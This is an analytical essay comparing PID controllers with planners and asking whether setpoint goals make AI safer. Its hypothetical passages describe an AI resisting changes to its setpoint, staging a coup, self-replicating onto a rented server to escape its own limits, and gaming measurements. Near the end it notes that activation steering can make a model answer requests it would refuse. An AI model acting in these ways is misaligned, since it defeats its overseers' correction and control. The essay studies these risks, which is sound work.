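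If the room is insulated so that heat escapes half as fast, each unit of output eventually warms it by 20° instead of 10°. With the outside air at 10°, an agent that really minimized that sum would now hold the room at about 19.4°. The controller still uses its old rule and settles at 18.9°. The weak description, that the controller acts as if it minimizes the sum, therefore holds only while the room stays the same.

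Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses a harsher test, the mistaken connection to a cooler that made the example controller fail earlier. A thermostat fails the first time it is rewired like this, and an agent that kept succeeding after such changes would need some way to track which mechanism does what. Levine cites a theorem by Richens and Everitt that makes this point precise for a simple class of decisions. If an agent is told about each change to its environment and responds almost optimally across a large enough family of changes, an observer who knows its utility function can extract an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices.

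Some researchers dispute that such tests reveal a fact about the agent. MacDermott and colleagues propose counting a decision as goal-directed towards a function to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing this function" predicts the decision well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness has no objective measure. The heated room example partly supports their argument, since the fit was perfect across changes in the weather but failed when the insulation changed. However, a planner's program contains a search, while the controller's contains one subtraction and one multiplication. That difference doesn't depend on the observer, although it may be very hard to find in a large neural network.

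A system's internal workings also matter because, Grace argues, conflicting preferences put it under pressure to change even if its behaviour looks consistent from outside. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy where they are, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second car is likely to drive off once the argument ends.

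Simple controllers can conflict without any such pressure. If the example room has two controllers, one heating towards 22° and the other cooling towards 18°, each with a gain of 0.4, the room settles at about 18.9°. The heater then adds 1.24° per hour and the cooler removes 0.36° per hour for as long as someone pays the energy bill. Grace grants that arguments about coherent preferences may not apply to things without preferences. In this case the pressure is on the owner, who has good reason to replace the two controllers with something less wasteful.

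### A planner with the same target

A maximizer in the strong sense can also have a setpoint. For example, a planner might choose whatever it expects will minimize (x − r)², the squared distance between a quantity x and its setpoint r. Levine describes a way to write goals as probability distributions over what the agent would like to observe. Someone whose distribution is concentrated near normal body temperature would be surprised to feel cold, and would dress more warmly to remove the surprise. Taking the logarithm of such a distribution gives a utility function, which for a bell curve centred on r is a constant minus a multiple of (x − r)². *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when a learning agent's reward is defined as a reduction in drive, maximizing reward is the same as minimizing deviation from the setpoints.

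So the planner and the controller have the same criterion for success, but they heat the room differently. Starting from 10°, the planner runs the heater at full power for about four hours, until the room reaches 20°, and then cuts the heater's output to 1° per hour. By that time the proportional controller has brought the room to about 16.9° and is reducing the heat as the room approaches 18°.

So far, the planner is only a better controller. The larger difference is that it can consider more kinds of action. Suppose tonight's forecast is −15°, and in that cold the heater can hold the room at only 15° even at full power. The planner can warm the room beforehand, hang thicker curtains, buy a second heater or lock out the person who keeps opening the window. It ranks these actions by their expected effect on (x − r)², and that formula doesn't penalize locking someone out any more than hanging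 curtains. The controller will do none of these things, because its rule outputs only a heater setting.

*Selection vs Control*, a LessWrong essay, distinguishes selection processes, which compare many explicit options, from control processes, which get only one path through the world and must steer as they go. A thermostat is a controller in this sense, and so is a chess program, since it cannot take back a move. But the chess program picks each move by searching through many possibilities, and according to the essay, the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

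A reader asked Vaniver how a controller would choose between gambles, such as two policies that might each create some lives and end others. He answered that utility maximization already includes weighing probabilities and looking ahead, but an engineer would have to add both to a controller. The engineer could feed possible actions into a simulator and treat the gap between the predicted and desired distributions of outcomes as the error. But judging which of two predicted distributions was closer to the desired one would require a function to compare them, and that function would be a utility function.

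### How controllers fail as goal-seekers

A controller's limited repertoire also has drawbacks. Kennaway's 2009 essay includes an exercise about a thermostat that turns the heating on at 20° and off at 21°. A candle placed beside the thermostat keeps it 5° warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat still stays between 20° and 21°, so the room sits at 15° or 16°. Better control does not help, because integral action would bring the thermometer reading to exactly the setpoint and leave the room exactly 5° too cold.

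In Kennaway's companion exercise, a medical practice has a target of never having a waiting list longer than four weeks. It meets the target by refusing to book appointments more than four weeks ahead, but patients still wait as long as before. Kennaway said this had really happened in the British National Health Service. The thermostat could neither cause nor detect the candle, which was there by accident, whereas the practice found its own way to satisfy the measurement. A planner whose goal was a thermometer reading of 20° could likewise light a candle on purpose. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies a version of this problem in learning agents with capped, homeostatic rewards. It gives the agents an extra action that produces reward but does nothing for the task.

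In another of Kennaway's exercises, a cruise control holds a car at 50 mph, but the switch that should disengage it when the driver brakes has failed. If the driver presses the brake gently, the accelerator pedal goes down and the speed stays the same. If the driver keeps trying to slow to 40 mph, the brake and engine work against each other until something breaks. The cruise control responds to braking as it would to a headwind or any other disturbance, because no signal in the loop identifies braking as the driver's decision.

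An unreachable setpoint produces the same persistence. If the example controller is set to 60°, which its heater can never reach with the outside air at 10°, it runs at full power indefinitely while the room stays at 40°, just as the maximizer would. With integral action, it would also wind up. A satisficer with a 60° threshold has no option that meets it, and what it does next depends on what its designer specified for that case. The controller's setpoint defines how much is enough, but it limits the controller's effort only if the controller can reach it.

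Some setpoints can be reached at first but become harder to reach over time. *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, warns against controllers whose setpoint is a rate of change, with the example of a greenhouse AI told to double the number of plants every week. The error stays at zero only while the doubling continues, and after 52 weeks that requires 2⁵², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, times the original number of plants. If the AI started with one plant and each plant occupied one square metre, the plants would cover the Earth's land about thirty times over.

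Some rates of change are safe to control, so Slime Mold Time Mold's conclusion that controlling any rate of change is bad is too broad. Cruise control, for example, harmlessly regulates speed, which is a rate of change. The distance travelled grows without limit, but only by 50 miles each hour. The growth required in the greenhouse increases exponentially because the target rate is relative to the number of plants already there, so meeting the target one week raises the amount of growth required the next.

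None of this applies to the derivative term in a PID controller. That term also involves a rate of change, but it only damps movement towards or away from a fixed setpoint, whereas the greenhouse's target is itself a rate of change.

Again, how badly the greenhouse goes wrong depends on the system correcting the error. A PID controller connected to a water valve would open the valve fully within a few weeks and keep missing its setpoint from then on, while a planner with the same setpoint would start looking for land.

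## Whether setpoint goals would make a capable AI safer

A planner with a setpoint goal has the same kind of target as a PID controller but not its fixed rule, so the good safety record of thermostats doesn't automatically carry over. Several writers still argue that this kind of target alone would make a capable AI much less dangerous. They are describing homeostatic agents, which have one or more setpoint goals.

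### Agents that come to rest

Slime Mold Time Mold argues that anything insatiable is dangerous. An agent built to maximize reward never has enough, so it always has a reason to continue. An agent that tries to bring its errors to zero can finish, like a person relaxing on a beach who wants nothing more.

The blog's main example is an AI that delivers packages for the US Postal Service. If it earned a reward for each delivery, it would maximize deliveries under the loosest definitions of "deliver" and "package". Slime Mold Time Mold expects this would probably end all life on Earth. If the AI had to minimize delivery time instead, it might stage a coup to stop anyone from sending packages, but it would then become inactive.

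The coup makes the reassuring half of the comparison less reassuring. One reader also doubted that the AI would sleep, since it might go on to seize as much matter as possible so that no one could ever send another package. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to make the same things useful, such as money, power and survival.

Slime Mold Time Mold looks to animals for an answer. Humans, dogs, deer and squid all work to correct errors such as hunger and cold, but none of them spends every spare moment gathering power. People spend some of that time watching television, for example. On this account, an animal seeks more power mainly when it lacks the means to correct an error, and otherwise it corrects the error with the means it has.

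Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, disputed this in a 2025 reply. He agrees that feedback control matters in the brain but thinks the textbook loop, with its setpoint and error signal, describes it too narrowly. His example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that help govern hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their output affects appetite, pain tolerance and how much heat the body generates. This is feedback, but Byrnes sees a setpoint in it only in a loose sense, and he sees no clear P, PI or PID rule.

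He later pointed readers to the idea of a "settling point", a level at which opposing influences happen to balance. The example room has one when its heater is stuck at 1° per hour. With the outside air at 10° it settles at 20°, though nothing in the heater specifies 20°. If some animal drives work like this, the calm of animals is weaker evidence for the safety of setpoints. Byrnes puts most people's restraint down partly to laziness and partly to inborn social and moral drives, which lead them to respect rules and seek acceptance. He adds that Hitler and Stalin had the same general kind of brain as everyone else. (Slime Mold Time Mold also mentions Hitler, as proof that an agent can be dangerous without being a maximizer.)

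### Errors that have not happened yet

In Byrnes's best counterexample, a mob boss credibly threatens an ambitious startup founder named Joe that he will murder Joe's two young children exactly ten years from today. Joe will then do most of what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. He will make friends with the police chief and accumulate money to hire guards. He will take care to stay alive for the ten years and avoid anything that might make him content to leave the world as it is, including LSD and Buddhist enlightenment.

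Joe's goal has an obvious "enough" point, because his children cannot be more than alive. The error is zero today and will probably stay at zero for ten years. A purely reactive controller would do nothing in that time. Joe acts now because he can predict a future error, as any capable planner could. Such an agent stops acting only when it expects its errors to stay at zero without further effort, which is rare in an uncertain world.

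Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips could never be completely sure that it had succeeded, even after making them. It would have a reason to count the paperclips again, inspect each one for defects, and build more computers to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. A goal with a fixed number of paperclips therefore puts no limit on the resources the AI could use for checking.

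A little algebra shows where the checking comes from. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and tries to minimize the expected squared error. For any uncertain count,

expected squared error = (expected count − 100)² + variance of the count

The AI's expected squared error is the squared gap between its expected count and the target, plus the variance, which measures its uncertainty about the count. The gap can reach zero, but the variance shrinks with every check and never quite disappears. Suppose the target is 100 paperclips, and the AI gives a 99% chance to 100 and a 1% chance to 99. The total is 0.01, nearly all of it variance. A camera that cuts the chance of a miscount to 0.1% lowers the total to 0.001, and a better camera would lower it further. A PID controller has no variance term, so it uses a sensor reading of 100 as the count and stops.

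Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have worked on "aspiration-based" designs that avoid this problem. Their agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. If one action is expected to yield 80 paperclips and another 120, the agent can meet a target of 100 by tossing a coin to choose between them. Once the expected count is 100, further checking brings the agent no closer to its goal. But an even gamble between 0 and 200 paperclips meets the target just as well, so the designers need other criteria, such as low impact, to choose among the many acceptable plans.

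### Several setpoints at once

Roland Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes giving an agent many setpoint goals and not just one. His simplest formula for the reward is

reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where each goal i has its own target and a weight wᵢ for its importance.

Squaring the distances gives the agent a reason to work on whichever goal is further from its target. Suppose two goals have equal weight, and one is 10 units from its target while the other is 2 units away, so the reward is −(100 + 4) = −104. A unit of effort closes one unit of either gap. Spending it on the goal that is further off raises the reward by 19, to −85, while spending it on the other raises the reward by only 3. If the formula used the plain distance, either choice would raise the reward by 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer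 the goal in worse shape. With nine more units of effort after the first, the agent would bring both gaps down to 1. Overshooting a target lowers the reward as much as falling short by the same amount, so extra food can't make up for a lack of water.

Pihlakas expects such an agent to do a job and then become less active, because each goal has a limit and pushing one to extremes tends to disturb the others. He acknowledges that an agent that always attended to its largest error might spend all its time walking between food and water. Worse, a target that is nearly impossible to reach could take up most of its effort. If one goal is 100 units off and a unit of effort closes only a tenth of a unit, that effort still gains about 20, more than twice the 9 gained by closing a whole unit of a gap of 5. Pihlakas's remedy is triage, in which the agent must sometimes abandon a goal, but the formula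 has no rule for when to do so.

Pihlakas also argues that homeostatic agents would accept correction more readily than maximizers, because they would assume that their setpoints may change. A PID controller does not resist a new setpoint, because it uses whatever setpoint it has at the moment. Whether a planner resists depends on how the designer writes its goal. If the goal is a room at 20°, the planner can predict that a change to 22° would leave the room 2° too warm by its present standard, which gives it a reason to block the change. If the goal is a room that matches the dial, the planner has no such reason, but in a cold room it could turn the dial down to the current temperature, which is easier than heating the room. Pihlakas says that the agent should neither resist changes to its targets nor bring them about, and that the details still need work and testing.

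### The lazy AI and its copy

In a comment on Pihlakas's post, Byrnes raised an objection about an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is lazy, so that every thought and action is mildly unpleasant to it. The AI would not build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy its own code there and delete the part that makes the copy lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to make the count more certain, with very little effort from the original. Byrnes compares this to a person who can't concentrate at a desk job and decides to take Adderall.

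The earlier numbers illustrate this. Suppose installing a camera takes the AI 0.005 units of effort, on the same scale as the squared error. The first camera reduces the squared error by 0.009, so the AI installs it. Another could reduce it by at most 0.001, so the AI stops there, as its designers hoped. But if launching the copy takes only 0.0005 units of effort, the AI launches it, because the copy's labour doesn't count towards the original's effort.

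Pihlakas agreed that this was plausible, but replied that homeostasis is one necessary property of a safe agent and was never meant to be sufficient. He also disputed that the copy would have no drawbacks, and said that no one should give a powerful agent a single goal. With several goals, the AI would have to consider how the copy's wall-building affected the others, and building more walls would bring diminishing returns. The main agent would also be accountable for whatever its copy did. He added that a customer who orders 100 paperclips probably means to take them away, so the count need not stay at 100 forever.

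When the target is nearly met, the AI can gain at most 0.001 by any means, so even a small penalty for launching copies would deter it. No fixed penalty is sure to deter an agent whose reward has no upper limit, so this is a real advantage of setpoint goals.

This holds only while the remaining expected error is small. If the AI estimates a 1% chance that a thief will empty the bin, the expected squared error is 0.01 × 100², or 100. That is 20,000 times the cost of a camera, and could justify building a fortress. Squaring the error makes the AI attend to neglected goals, but it also makes the AI devote heavy resources to guarding against rare disasters. As Pihlakas's remark about the customer suggests, an AI whose task ends at delivery has no reason to guard the bin afterwards. But that protection comes from a time limit on the task and has little to do with the setpoint.

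Having several goals is less of a safeguard than Pihlakas suggests. Diminishing returns lead an agent to switch tasks when its time and attention are scarce, but making a copy of itself gives it more of both. Byrnes objected that the AI can eat lunch while the copy builds the fortress. The other goals restrain the copy only if they cover what it damages. A homeostatic agent with setpoints only for paperclips, electricity and spending would still be indifferent to a neighbour's garden. Pihlakas does want to include goals such as low impact and avoiding harm to people. These would provide most of the protection, but they are about as hard to define for a homeostatic agent as for any other.

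One commenter on his post liked the design for agents that have roughly human ability, run at human speed and can't make many copies of themselves. Limiting the claim to such agents seems about right to me, if "human ability" also implies a limited capacity to foresee and insure against remote threats.

Byrnes's remaining objection would apply even if homeostatic agents were perfectly safe. If one developer builds an AI that does a decent job and then stops, another developer may still build a tireless one, because tireless AIs earn more money and do more impressive things. Companies want systems that can make a billion dollars through inventive planning, and a system that only keeps warehouse stock at the right level can't do that. A designer might also aim for a limited goal and accidentally train the AI to pursue an open-ended one.

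### Language models asked to hold a setpoint

Experiments can test that last worry. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025, revised February 2026) tested whether language models can pursue setpoint goals for a long time when their instructions describe those goals. It used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps each.

In the simplest task, the model regulates one internal level, similar to hunger. At each step it reads the current level and replies with the number of potatoes to consume. The level also rises or falls at random by a few units. The model cannot consume a negative amount, so when the level is too high it can only wait. A harder version has two independent levels, each with a target of 100. In both versions, the model gets a reward report after every step and keeps a history of earlier messages.

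Both models largely succeeded with one setpoint, and the rare failures did not run away. Both failed systematically with two setpoints, usually by consuming far too much for one of the levels. Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not give failure rates. Their post with Datta Gupta about the same experiments, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, explains that averages would hide the pattern, because failures begin at different steps and either level may run away. That is a fair reason to avoid averages, but a count of failed runs would not have the same problem, and a reader could make one from the public raw logs.

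The published excerpts show how the failures begin. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within about 10 units of their targets in the steps shown up to step 41. It then began to consume for the second level at every step, although that level was already high, and by step 91 the level was 210 units above its target. In another run, the amount it consumed for the second level grew from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99, when that level was 10,984 units too high. While the second level rose a hundredfold in that run, the model regulated the first much as a thermostat would, keeping it within about 10 units of its target throughout the excerpts. When the first level fell 6 units short at step 99, the model consumed exactly 6 units for it at the next step.

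Subtracting each level from its target and consuming only the shortfall, if there was one, would have avoided all of this. The models evidently could follow such a rule, since they did so for dozens of steps. Pihlakas and colleagues report that once models flip, "they usually do not recover". In one run, GPT-4o mini waited while an excess of 48 units fell to 31, but then started consuming again and finished 131 units over the target.

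The benchmark also includes a task with diminishing returns, in which the model divides up to 10 units per step between two resources and each further unit of a resource earns less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it put all 10 units into the first resource and ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Performance improved with an explicit hint to balance the two resources, but such failures still occurred.

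Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximization because so much of machine learning assumes it, or that training that adds up different rewards linearly may favour extremes. In a later version of *BioBlue* they favour another explanation, that a model increasingly copies the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following the instructions. That would fit the run in which consumption rose by 5 units at a time. They leave open why it happens only with several objectives.

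These experiments provide little evidence about whether setpoint goals are safe. The models received their setpoints in a prompt, and no one had trained them to care about those levels, so the failures concern how well a model sticks to an instruction. The experiments also rewarded consumption as well as staying near the target, which makes the results harder to interpret. Both models date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a replication on the far more capable models released since. The nearest later work, *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), has five language models track a changing temperature for about 360 one-minute steps. Its competing objective is to limit use of the heater or the fan, so it does not test whether a model can hold two setpoints at once.

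Engineers have also applied PID control inside language models. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations as it runs. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that common versions amount to proportional control, acting across the model's successive layers instead of over time. These versions therefore leave a steady offset, which an integral term removes. But the setpoint is an average activation over examples the operator chose, and the model itself has no goal of reaching it. In one application, the operator uses the method to make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
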